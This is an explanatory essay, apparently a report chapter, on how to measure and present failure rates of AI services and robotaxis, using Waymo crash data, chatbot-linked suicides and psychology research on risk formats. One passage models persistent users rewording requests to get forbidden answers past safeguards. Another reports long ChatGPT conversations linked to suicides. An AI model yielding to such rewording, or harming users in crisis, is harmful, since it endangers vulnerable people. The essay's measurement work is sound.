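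OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 do include an alternative, because the company also simulated the old model. If Sol gives about 2.6 billion answers a week, the low estimate from earlier, replacing GPT-5.5 adds roughly 500,000 answers with disallowed sexual content and removes around 300,000 bad answers about mental health each week. Combining these into a net increase of 200,000 would treat an explicit story as equal to a harmful reply to someone in crisis.

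## Separate the failures by situation, group and severity

Suppose the medicine service fails on 0.5 percent of questions from 99 percent of its users. The other 1 percent write in a language it handles badly, and it fails on half of their questions. If everyone asks equally often, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.995%

The operator can accurately report a failure rate of "about 1 percent", but no user faces that rate. A small group asks 1 percent of the questions and gets half of all the failures, so its failure rate is about 50 percent. The rate for everyone else is about 0.5 percent.

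The overall failure rate can fall while the minority's rate rises. If an update cuts the majority's failure rate to 0.25 percent and raises the minority's to 60 percent, the overall rate falls to about 0.85 percent.

### Report the worst group with its sample size

The simplest remedy is to report a second figure beside the average, such as "1 percent of all questions, and 50 percent of questions in the worst-served language (50 of 100 tested)". The sample size belongs there because a random test includes few questions from a small group. If the language made up 1 percent of traffic, a test of 1,000 questions would include about ten in that language. If five of those ten failed, the exact 95 percent interval would run from 19 to 81 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent for 50 failures in 100 questions. The operator can collect extra questions from the small group instead of enlarging the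 whole test, then weight each group by its share of real traffic to get the overall rate.

When an operator compares many groups to find the worst one, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. For example, if the true failure rate is 1 percent in each of 20 groups and the operator tests 100 questions from each, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one group will have a measured rate of 3 percent or more. The operator can usually find out whether the problem is real by retesting that group with new questions.

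Failures may cluster by situation rather than by type of user. A service might fail mostly in long conversations or on questions about children's doses, and a breakdown by users' language or age would not show either pattern.

### People who look for failures

Ordinary users mostly ask a question once, but someone who wants an answer the system is supposed to refuse will keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, the chance of success is 10 percent within ten attempts, 63 percent within 100 and 95 percent within 300. If the chance per attempt is reduced to 0.1 percent, the same person needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of work instead of five, which would discourage many people but not someone who has a program to send the requests.

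The overall failure rate barely reflects how often persistent users succeed. Suppose that each day a service gives a million answers, and 50 people each make 100 attempts to get a forbidden one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, they will get about 50 forbidden answers. That is only 0.005 percent of the day's answers, but about 63 percent of those people will have got at least one.

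Real attempts are seldom independent. People learn from refusals, and rewording one request in Angell and colleagues' tests raised the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to 19 percent. But a safeguard that blocks every version of a request will block the thousandth attempt too. So it is better to measure directly how often people succeed with a given amount of effort than to calculate it from a rate per attempt. A developer could report that two of 20 skilled testers got a forbidden answer within ten hours, and say what tools they had. With only 20 testers, the interval on that 10 percent runs from 1 to 32 percent. The figure can also become outdated suddenly, because someone who finds a method can publish it, and others can then succeed on their first attempt.

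### Weight failures by severity

With p for the probability of each kind of failure and s for its severity, the expected harm is

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + p₃ × s₃ + …

Here is a possible breakdown of the medicine service's 1 percent failure rate, with harm measured in days of healthy life lost:

| Kind of failure | Number per million answers | Days lost per failure | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
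| Misspelt or confusing answer | 9,900 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Wrong dose that causes a short illness | 99 | 3 | 297 |
| Fatal dose | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The fatal dose accounts for one in every 10,000 failures and does 96 percent of the harm. If the operator fixed nine-tenths of the misspelt answers, the failure rate would drop from 1 percent to 0.11 percent. The operator could then change its claim from "99 percent safe" to "99.9 percent safe", but the expected harm would fall by less than 1 percent. If the same update also doubled the number of fatal doses, the failure rate would still drop by 89 percent while the harm nearly doubled.

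People disagree about how many short illnesses are as bad as a death, so publishing the number of failures in each class lets readers apply their own weights. The total harm is also very uncertain when one rare class dominates it. If the operator's estimate of fatal doses comes from a single death in a million answers, the exact 95% interval is 0.025 to 5.6 deaths per million, and the total harm could be from about 650 to 56,000 days.

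### Deaths one at a time and all at once

Safety engineers use F-N curves to tell a hundred separate deaths from one accident that kills a hundred people. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the number of events per year that kill N or more people. Suppose system A kills one person a year, always one at a time, and system B kills 100 people at once, on average once a century:

| Deaths in one event | System A, events per year | System B, events per year |
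|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0.01 |

The curve's horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and its vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. The curve can never rise as N grows, because every event that kills 100 people also kills at least ten. A long flat stretch, like system B's, means that nearly all accidents are large. Adding up F for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected deaths per year, which is 1 for both systems (1 × 1 for A and 100 × 0.01 for B). Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a gap that looks small can be a factor of ten. Some regulators draw limit lines on these charts.

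Anyone reporting software failures has to decide what counts as one event. If a faulty update gives 100 people a fatal dose over a weekend, the operator could plot one event with 100 deaths or 100 events with one death each. The shared cause is a good reason to plot the deaths as one event.

### Expected shortfall and heavy tails

Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose a service's failures cost 1,000 euros a day on 990 days out of 1,000, 10,000 euros on nine days, and 1 million euros on the remaining day. The average is 2,080 euros a day. An operator could also say that costs stay at 1,000 euros on 99 percent of days, which is true but leaves out the ten most expensive days. The expected shortfall at the 99 percent level is the average loss on the worst 1 percent of days, which here is 109,000 euros.

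Nearly all of that 109,000 comes from one day. If that day had cost 10,000 euros like the other bad days, the expected shortfall would have been 10,000. An estimate from a short record therefore depends on whether the record happens to include a disaster.

Averages have the same weakness when severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large harms are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose nine failures in ten do 1 unit of harm, and each tenfold increase in harm is ten times rarer, up to a maximum of 1 million units. The true average is 6.4 units per failure, but most samples of 1,000 failures would average between 2 and 5 because they contain none of the largest failures. A single failure of 1 million units would raise a sample's average above 1,000. Without a maximum, there would be no finite true average, and the sample average would never converge, however many failures the operator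 counted. When severity is heavy-tailed, readers learn more from the number of failures above each of several severity levels, and from the worst failure so far, than from an average.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a breakdown by place, type of crash and severity. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

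| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

The 95 percent reduction matters most but is based on the least data. Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent, and even 85 percent would be a very large improvement.

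An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also found fewer injury crashes, with a drop of 81 percent over about 50 million miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives results by city for all crashes serious enough to report to the police, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin. The Austin result means little, because all four cities together had only 64 such crashes. In Waymo's newer figures, Austin has 84 percent fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles, but injury crashes are a different class from police-reportable crashes.

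Relative reductions can also mislead readers about which city has the lower crash rate. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71 percent fewer in Phoenix, yet its cars have fewer injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67). San Francisco has the larger reduction because human drivers there crash more than three times as often as in Phoenix. Of the five cities, Los Angeles has the highest rate, at 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, and the smallest reduction, at 65 percent.

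The improvement also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, so this type makes up almost half of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

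In one of those cases, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error. An SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison excludes such crashes because police data for human drivers exclude them too. This makes the comparison fair, but the 82 percent figure therefore omits a kind of harm these cars may be especially likely to cause.

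Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the comparison because about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in the cars to injure (Zipper 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). The empty miles probably explain only a small part of the difference, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82 percent. Koopman also argues that companies should restart the count after a major software update. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller portions would make the results less certain. Both are right, and the disagreement is hardest to resolve for the rarest crashes.

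### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles and had been present at two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him. Those two crashes can make Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers or much safer:

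| Way of counting | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per death, with each death counted in full for Waymo | 64 million | 80 million |
| Miles per involvement in a fatal crash | 64 million | 56 million |
| Miles per death, with each death shared among the vehicles involved | 270 million | 80 million |

A Berkeley researcher quoted by Zipper used the first comparison. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* correctly objects that it mixes two methods. The human figure counts each death once for all the vehicles in a crash, while Waymo's counts the whole death against one vehicle. But the other two comparisons rest on two crashes, and the interval for Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes runs from one in 18 million miles to one in 524 million. More driving will narrow it slowly. Two deaths would raise the distance required in Kalra and Paddock's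 RAND study from 275 million miles to about 580 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles.

It also remains unclear how to classify some deaths. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison does not include this death because the data end in June and Dallas is not among the five areas covered.

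The Argument concludes that Waymo's cars will almost certainly have fewer deaths, since they have far fewer injuries, serious injuries and airbag crashes. That inference is reasonable for city streets but weaker for freeways, because Waymo's comparison excludes them and speeds there are higher.

### Freeways and other particular situations

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

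Waymo then filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy when it announced that recall. The other covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for that one, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not count toward the crash rates even if Waymo included freeways. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 incidents in the recall filing between 1 October and 9 November. At the 500,000 paid rides a week reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that is about one incident in 260,000 rides. But most rides never come near a closed freeway lane. The rate that matters to a road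 worker is how often a Waymo enters a closed lane when it comes across one. The 11 incidents would put that rate at 0.1 percent if the cars came across 11,000 closed lanes, or 50 percent if they came across 22.

Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May and issued a recall in June after at least 13 similar incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Other recalls have concerned flooded roads and stopped school buses. Federal investigators are now examining whether the school bus remedy failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo installed it. A low average failure rate doesn't show that a fix for one situation has worked, so the operator has to test that situation again.

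The 82 percent reduction and the freeway ban are compatible, because the ban leaves the cars on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strong. Koopman, as quoted by Infobae, warns that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Waymo's dashboard gives plenty of detail about city crashes, but a reader who relied on it alone would not have learned about the construction zones.

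### Severe harm linked to chatbots

Nobody has a rate for some of the worst harms. In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting. Some of the cases also involved other AI models. Digital Trends, which summarizes the report, adds that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

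Dividing these nine cases by ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users gives about one in 100 million. That figure is almost meaningless, though it sounds reassuring, because the numerator includes only cases that reached a court or a journalist, and the denominator includes hundreds of millions of people who may never have had a long conversation about their distress.

Collections of incidents have the same limits on a larger scale. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, explains that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and so overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analyzed 499 incidents from this database and a similar one, and caution that the collection probably does not represent how often harms occur. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harm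 that builds over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, is unlikely to appear. A rise in reports may also reflect more press coverage or more users.

The cases can show that a kind of harm is possible and establish a minimum count. If investigators confirm that a chatbot contributed to five deaths, the true number is at least five. It could be much larger, because families may never see the conversations.

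Establishing cause is difficult even in a single case. About one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 90,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would have used it shortly before. So having used a chatbot before a suicide is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. A transcript is much better, because it can show whether the chatbot encouraged a plan or urged the person to get help, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

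National statistics would not settle the matter either. If the chatbot caused 1,000 additional deaths among those users, the total would rise by about 1 percent, which normal yearly variation could easily hide. The chatbot might also prevent some deaths, and those would never appear in a lawsuit or an incident database. Researchers could learn more by comparing people in distress whose conversations went well with similar people whose conversations went badly. They could also track what happened when a company replaced one model with another, though many other things change at the same time.

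The cases are most useful for showing developers where to test, and these point to long conversations, which tests with a single question and answer would miss. OpenAI reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but the rate is per response, and bad responses can add up over a long conversation. The share of conversations that go wrong and the severity of the worst response in each would be more informative about the risk to someone in crisis.

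## Choose between words, percentages and counts

Suppose the medicine service gives a million answers a day, and one in every 10,000 contains a wrong dose. Its operator could write that wrong doses are "rare", that 0.01 percent of answers contain one, that 99.99 percent do not, or that the service gives 100 wrong doses a day. All four are true, but experiments show that readers react quite differently to statements like these.

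In some experiments, psychologists test whether people understand a number, for instance whether they can remember it, compare it with another or work out how many people it affects. In others, they measure how large or worrying the risk seems. A format can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Nearly all of this research comes from medicine, where leaflets have to describe the side effects of drugs.

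### Words such as "rare"

In 1998 the European Commission gave five words fixed meanings for the side effects in medicine leaflets. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials in which people read either one of these words or a number and then estimated the chance of the side effect. The table compares their estimates and adds what each word would mean for a service that gives a million answers a day:

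| Word | Official meaning | Failures a day in a million answers | How much higher estimates were with the word than with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 100,000 or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10 percentage points |
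| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 100 | No pooled figure |

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also discusses one of the trials, which involved 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18 percent on average, 450 times the actual figure of 0.04 percent. Patients who read the number gave an average estimate of 2.1 percent, still about 50 times too high.

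Numbers reduce the error but don't remove it. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9 to 50 percent of the people who read a number gave the correct probability. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some struggled with numbers, while others may have assumed that their own risk was above average.

Other words don't seem to help regulators fix this much. In one study that Büchter and colleagues cite, patients took "almost never" to mean about 10 percent and "rarely" about 7.5 percent. Moving the boundaries is difficult because the evidence conflicts. The estimates in the trials suggest that "common" should cover higher risks than it does now. *Risk communication in clinical trials* describes the opposite exercise, in which patients saw a frequency and chose the word. For 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", 45 percent chose "common". This suggests that "common" should cover lower risks,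 so no single boundary would fit both results.

European guidance now pairs the word with a number. But in a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues summarize, adding the word raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. Readers seem to rely less on the number when the word is beside it.

Words can also describe a risk without indicating its size. LaCour (2021), in *There is a very remote chance of inciting fear*, distinguishes phrases such as "very rarely", which indicate a small risk, from phrases such as "there is a chance", which indicate only that something is possible. LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Lost In The "Realm Of Possibility"*, then gave 3,207 people a choice between two options and varied the wording of the risk of a bad outcome. "Realm of possibility" phrases, which they had found in real risk announcements,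 made the risk seem substantially higher than any other format did. People also disagree about what such phrases mean. In an online quiz by Kucharski, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of estimates of all the phrases tested. An operator who writes "it is possible for the service to give a wrong dose" may therefore alarm some readers and reassure others without telling any of them how large the risk is.

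Words can still help readers interpret risk. In their review *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues point out that even people who can read a number may not know whether it is good or bad. They suggest that a label such as "high risk" might work better when readers mainly need to know whether to act, but they say this still needs evidence. A report can use a label to judge a number but not to replace it, since "low", a common label in AI developers' reports, is no more precise than "rare".

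### "99 percent safe" and "1 percent unsafe"

Attribute framing means describing the same thing by its successes or by its failures. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 466 findings from 161 articles on how lay readers react to health probabilities. In all 11 findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought success more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the matching chance of failure.

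For bad outcomes, such as side effects, the evidence is more mixed. In four of eight findings, people thought the bad outcome was more likely when they read the chance of it happening than when they read the chance of avoiding it. The other four findings, and two on worry, showed no difference. So "99 percent safe" will probably make a service look better than "1 percent unsafe", but the effect may not always be large.

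Framing can even change what people experience. Yang and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the standard wording about side effects, 54.5 percent blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2 percent of those whose leaflet framed the risk positively. This benefits patients, since expecting a headache can help to bring one on. It is a poor argument for framing software failures positively, because the reader's expectations don't affect whether a dose is wrong.

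An operator can avoid choosing between a success frame and a failure frame by giving both counts: "Of every 10,000 answers, one contains a wrong dose and 9,999 do not." If there is room for only one count, the failure count is the better choice, because the success rate hardly changes even when failures double.

### "1 in 20" and "5 in 100"

People tend to see "1 in 20" as a bigger risk than "5 in 100". Pighin and colleagues described this 1-in-X effect in 2011, and researchers have since argued about how much it matters.

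Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, asked 975 people to judge the risk of catching various diseases abroad. Half read ratios that began with 1, such as a 1 in 13 chance of malaria in Kenya, and half read the same risks in forms such as 7 in 91. The groups' average judgements differed by 0.63 standard deviations when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but by only 0.19 when they answered with a number. Psychologists often count a difference of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. On the numerical scales both groups overestimated the risks, by 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and 3.5 with the other ratios.

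In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich ran three experiments with 1,912 British adults to test whether the effect carries over to decisions. Participants decided whether to cancel a trip because of malaria, or whether to refuse a steroid because of its side effects. Overall, the "1 in X" form raised the odds of the cautious choice by 32 percent. If 30 percent of people would refuse the drug after reading "5 in 100", about 36 percent would refuse it after reading "1 in 20". The first two experiments gave larger increases, of 45 and 61 percent, so the third must have given a smaller one. In the third, people decided on a later screen, as they often would in life. All the decisions were hypothetical.

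The effect of the "1 in X" format is small, but it could change many decisions if it pushes in the same direction over millions of consultations. The format is common. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2017) asked 131 British family doctors how they would tell a pregnant woman about the risk of Down syndrome, and the doctors picked "1 in X" in 80 percent of cases. *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*, the article reporting this result, also found the format in nearly half of the sentences with medical probabilities on the website of Britain's National Health Service.

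Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings that show the effect and six that do not, and they grade the evidence as strong. The grade reflects how consistent and credible the findings are, so even a small effect can be strongly supported. But in experiments by LaCour and colleagues, "1 in X" did not always make risks seem higher than percentages did. Perceived risk also fell as the real probability rose. One possible reason is that this format uses larger numbers for smaller risks, so a hurried reader may take 1 in 1,000 for more than 1 in 100.

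Ease of comparison matters more in reports on AI than the 1-in-X effect does, because their readers often compare systems. In London, facial recognition gives a false alert for one in 300,000 faces, and one in 208 of its alerts is false. Readers need a moment to see which rate is higher and longer to see by how much. With a shared denominator, the rates are about 3 per million faces and 4,800 per million alerts. The 1-in-X effect may not apply to rates this low, since the risks in the experiment by Sirota and colleagues ranged from 1.2 to 33 percent.

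### Large counts and neglected denominators

Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, recounts an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein. Participants could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and the large bowl held 100, nine of them red. People knew that the small bowl offered better odds, 10 percent against 9, but felt more likely to win with the large one because it had more red beans. This tendency to notice the count and neglect the total is called ratio bias, or denominator neglect.

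In two experiments that Yamagishi published in 1997, people's feelings about a risk depended more on the numerator than on the denominator, according to Ancker and colleagues. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this effect. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor reported in 2000 that clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more dangerous if they read that 10 of 100 similar patients would harm someone than if they read that 10 percent would.

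The 1-in-X experiments found that "1 in 10" seems larger than "10 in 100", the opposite of what denominator neglect predicts. Sirota and colleagues explain that ratio bias usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, and the 1-in-X effect when they judge one alone. This probably accounts for part of the conflict, but it can't account for all of it, because Jie found signs of denominator neglect among people who saw only one format each.

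Jie asked 622 people to imagine a business trip to a country of 1 billion people, 100,000 of whom had COVID-19. Each person read one version of the infection rate and rated the risk of traveling from 1 (not risky at all) to 5 (extremely risky). The versions included:

| What people read | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.70 |
| 0.0001 (100,000 people in total) | 2.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.61 |
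| 1,000 in 10,000,000 | 2.56 |
| 10,000 in 100,000,000 | 2.88 |
| 100,000 people in total | 2.86 |

The decimal made the risk seem much lower than any other version. Among the ratios, changing the denominator made no detectable difference up to 10 million, but perceived risk rose beyond that. The evidence for this rise is weak, because it only just reached significance on a test that checked only for a rise. In an earlier experiment with 350 people, the total also seemed riskier than the smaller ratios. Leaving out the country's population made no significant difference in that experiment, which suggests that people made little use of the denominator even when they had it.

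Jie also tested another explanation, proposed by Koehler and Macchi in 2004, that an unlikely event carries more weight when people can easily imagine examples of it. In Koehler and Macchi's experiments, participants read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched blood from the crime scene, and were told that 0.001 percent of other people would match by chance. They found the DNA evidence convincing in a town of 500, where nobody else would be expected to match, but less convincing in a town of 5 million, where 50 other people would match and any of them might be the murderer. One example was enough to make the evidence less convincing, and a second made no further difference.

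On this account, "one in a million" stays abstract until readers learn that the service gives a million answers a day and picture one actual person each day. But the account doesn't fit Jie's results well. Every version in the table implies the same 100,000 infected people, so all of them should have seemed equally risky. Perhaps readers of "0.0001" didn't work out that it implied any infected people.

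A report that gives both a rate and a total count also has to choose a format for the rate. Jie ran two further experiments with about 400 people each, using a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, the total alone scored 49, but adding the rate as a decimal lowered the score to between 30 and 32, close to the 27 for the decimal alone. In the second, the score stayed at about 45 when "1 in 10,000" was added to the total.

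### Pictures of the whole group

An icon array is a grid of small figures or blocks, with some colored to represent the people affected. It shows the numerator and denominator together, which makes the denominator harder to neglect. In the review by Ancker and colleagues, a chance of 4 in 100 seemed smaller as four colored icons among 96 plain ones than as a written number, but it seemed larger when the picture contained only the four colored icons. Both results have strong support. Adding a full array to a written rate such as "4 in 100" did not change how large the risk seemed or how much people worried.

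Icon arrays stop being practical at about 1 in 1,000, where a grid of 1,000 icons has only one colored icon. A rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 10,000 icons, and few readers could tell the two grids apart without counting. At 1 in a million, the icons would fill a square meter even if each were only one square millimeter. Researchers have hardly tested such large pictures. In one experiment in the review, sheets covered with very many dots worked no differently from numbers. In another, arrays with larger denominators increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

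The medicine service could still use an array for a subgroup in which failures are more frequent. If 2 percent of the answers that state a dose are wrong, two colored icons among 100 show that clearly. For very small rates, some designers use a number line on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. In five findings, risks seemed higher, and in most cases more worrying, on such a line than as "1 in X". However, the lines also showed other risks for comparison, which may have caused the effect.

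### Understanding and alarm

In Jie's experiments, some participants rated the risk from a virus and also estimated how many people in the country had it, choosing quickly from a list. Among those who had read a ratio such as "1 in 10,000", 46 percent chose the right answer, compared with only 28 percent of those who had read "0.0001". Nearly all the others who had read the decimal chose too low a number. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. Still, the decimal was both the most reassuring format and the least understood, and it may have reassured people because they underestimated how many had the virus.

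An operator who wanted to calm readers could cite such experiments in favor of decimals. Whether that is good communication depends on its purpose. In *Risk Communication in Health*, Bodemer and Gaissmaier distinguish persuading people, which succeeds if they change their behavior, from informing them, which succeeds if they know more afterwards. They favor informing because people with different values can reasonably make different decisions about the same risk. The case for informing is even stronger when a company reports its own failures, since it benefits if readers worry too little.

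Needless alarm also does harm. In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100 percent. The absolute increase was about 1.4 in 10,000. Büchter and colleagues recount that many women stopped taking the pills, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

Examples can also alarm readers. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about people who suffered a side effect make it seem more likely, even when the number is given too. A transcript of one wrong dose shows how serious the failure can be but not how often it happens, so the rate needs to appear right next to it.

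Before publishing, the operator could show a draft to a few dozen readers and ask how many of a million answers they expect to contain a wrong dose and, separately, how worried they are. If most of them get the number wrong, the format has failed, even if they aren't worried.

### Where the reviews agree and where they conflict

The evidence on how probability formats affect alarm is much better than the evidence on how they affect understanding. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers 218 findings on whether people can find, remember, compare and calculate with probabilities, and grades most of the evidence as weak or insufficient. One of the better-supported results is that people calculate more accurately with rates that share a denominator. People also seem to remember whole numbers better than decimals,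 though the evidence for this comes from one large study.

There is even less evidence about what people do afterwards. Ancker and colleagues reviewed effects on perception and behavior and found at least moderate evidence that the "1 in X" form, stories and framing change behavior or intentions. Yang and colleagues looked at 27 studies of official medicine information, and none directly showed fewer medication errors or injuries.

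The reviews disagree on whether frequencies seem larger than equivalent percentages. Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that "10 percent" and "10 in 100" seem equally large. Bonner and colleagues cite experiments in which frequencies seemed larger, especially to people less comfortable with numbers and possibly when the percentages are small. The clinicians in the study by Slovic and colleagues also reacted more strongly to the frequency. The choice probably matters little for a rate of 10 percent, but nobody really knows whether it matters for 0.01 percent.

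The advice of Bonner and colleagues becomes hard to follow when rates are very small. They report that people understand frequencies such as 1 in 1,000 more easily than percentages below 1 percent, that small denominators such as 100 are easier than large ones such as 10,000, and that a single number such as a percentage is easier to compare than a frequency. A rate of 0.01 percent can't be written as a whole number over a small denominator. A reasonable solution is to put the denominator in the heading of a table, such as "wrong doses per 10,000 answers", and a single whole number in each row. This avoids decimals and lets readers compare single numbers, though nobody seems to have tested it for rates so low.

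Whatever the format, readers need to know what the rate is a share of. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a 30 to 50 percent chance of sexual problems. She may conclude that something will go wrong in a third of her own sexual encounters, when the doctor means that a third or more of patients have problems. "A 1 percent chance of a wrong answer" is just as ambiguous, because it could mean 1 percent of answers or 1 percent of users.

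None of these experiments asked people about the failure rate of an AI system. Most used risks above 1 percent, whereas AI developers often report rates of a few in 100,000. The participants usually judged a danger to themselves from one drug or one trip, while people may use a chatbot thousands of times. The reviews by Ancker and colleagues cover only patients and other lay readers, but many people who read AI safety reports are specialists. The results for words and shared denominators will probably apply to AI, because they depend more on how people read and calculate than on the subject. The size of the 1-in-X effect, or how alarming a large count seems, could easily differ for AI.

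| What the reader wants to do | Format to use | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how large one small rate is | A number instead of a word, such as "3 in 10,000 answers" | Strong for numbers over the official side-effect words; weak on which kind of number |
| Compare two systems or versions | Whole numbers with the same denominator | Moderate to strong for calculating with rates; untested for very small ones |
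| Judge a rate without the pull of framing | Failures and successes together | Moderate to strong that framing matters; the remedy is a judgment |
| Picture the share of people affected | An icon array that shows the whole group, down to about 1 in 1,000 | Strong that it makes risks seem smaller than numbers do; weak on understanding |
| Grasp the total number of failures | The count, with the rate and the number of uses beside it | Weak, mainly from Jie's experiments on COVID-19 |

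## Add comparisons and state the uncertainty

Someone who reads that the medicine service gives one wrong dose in 10,000 answers may not know whether that rate is good. Comparing it with the rate for an older version, a familiar danger or a human pharmacist can help. But the choice of comparison can make the same rate look alarming or trivial, and a neat comparison can keep readers from noticing that the estimate is poor.

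### The contraceptive pill warning of 1995

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins. About one in 7,000 women on older pills had such a clot each year, so doubling the risk meant one more case in 7,000. The committee advised around 1.5 million women to change pills, according to The Independent. If they had all stayed on the newer pills, they would have had roughly 210 more clots a year than on the older ones, few of them fatal. The committee also announced an absolute rate, which The Independent's *The risks of telling all* gives as 1.5 cases per 10,000 women, but the warning still caused alarm.

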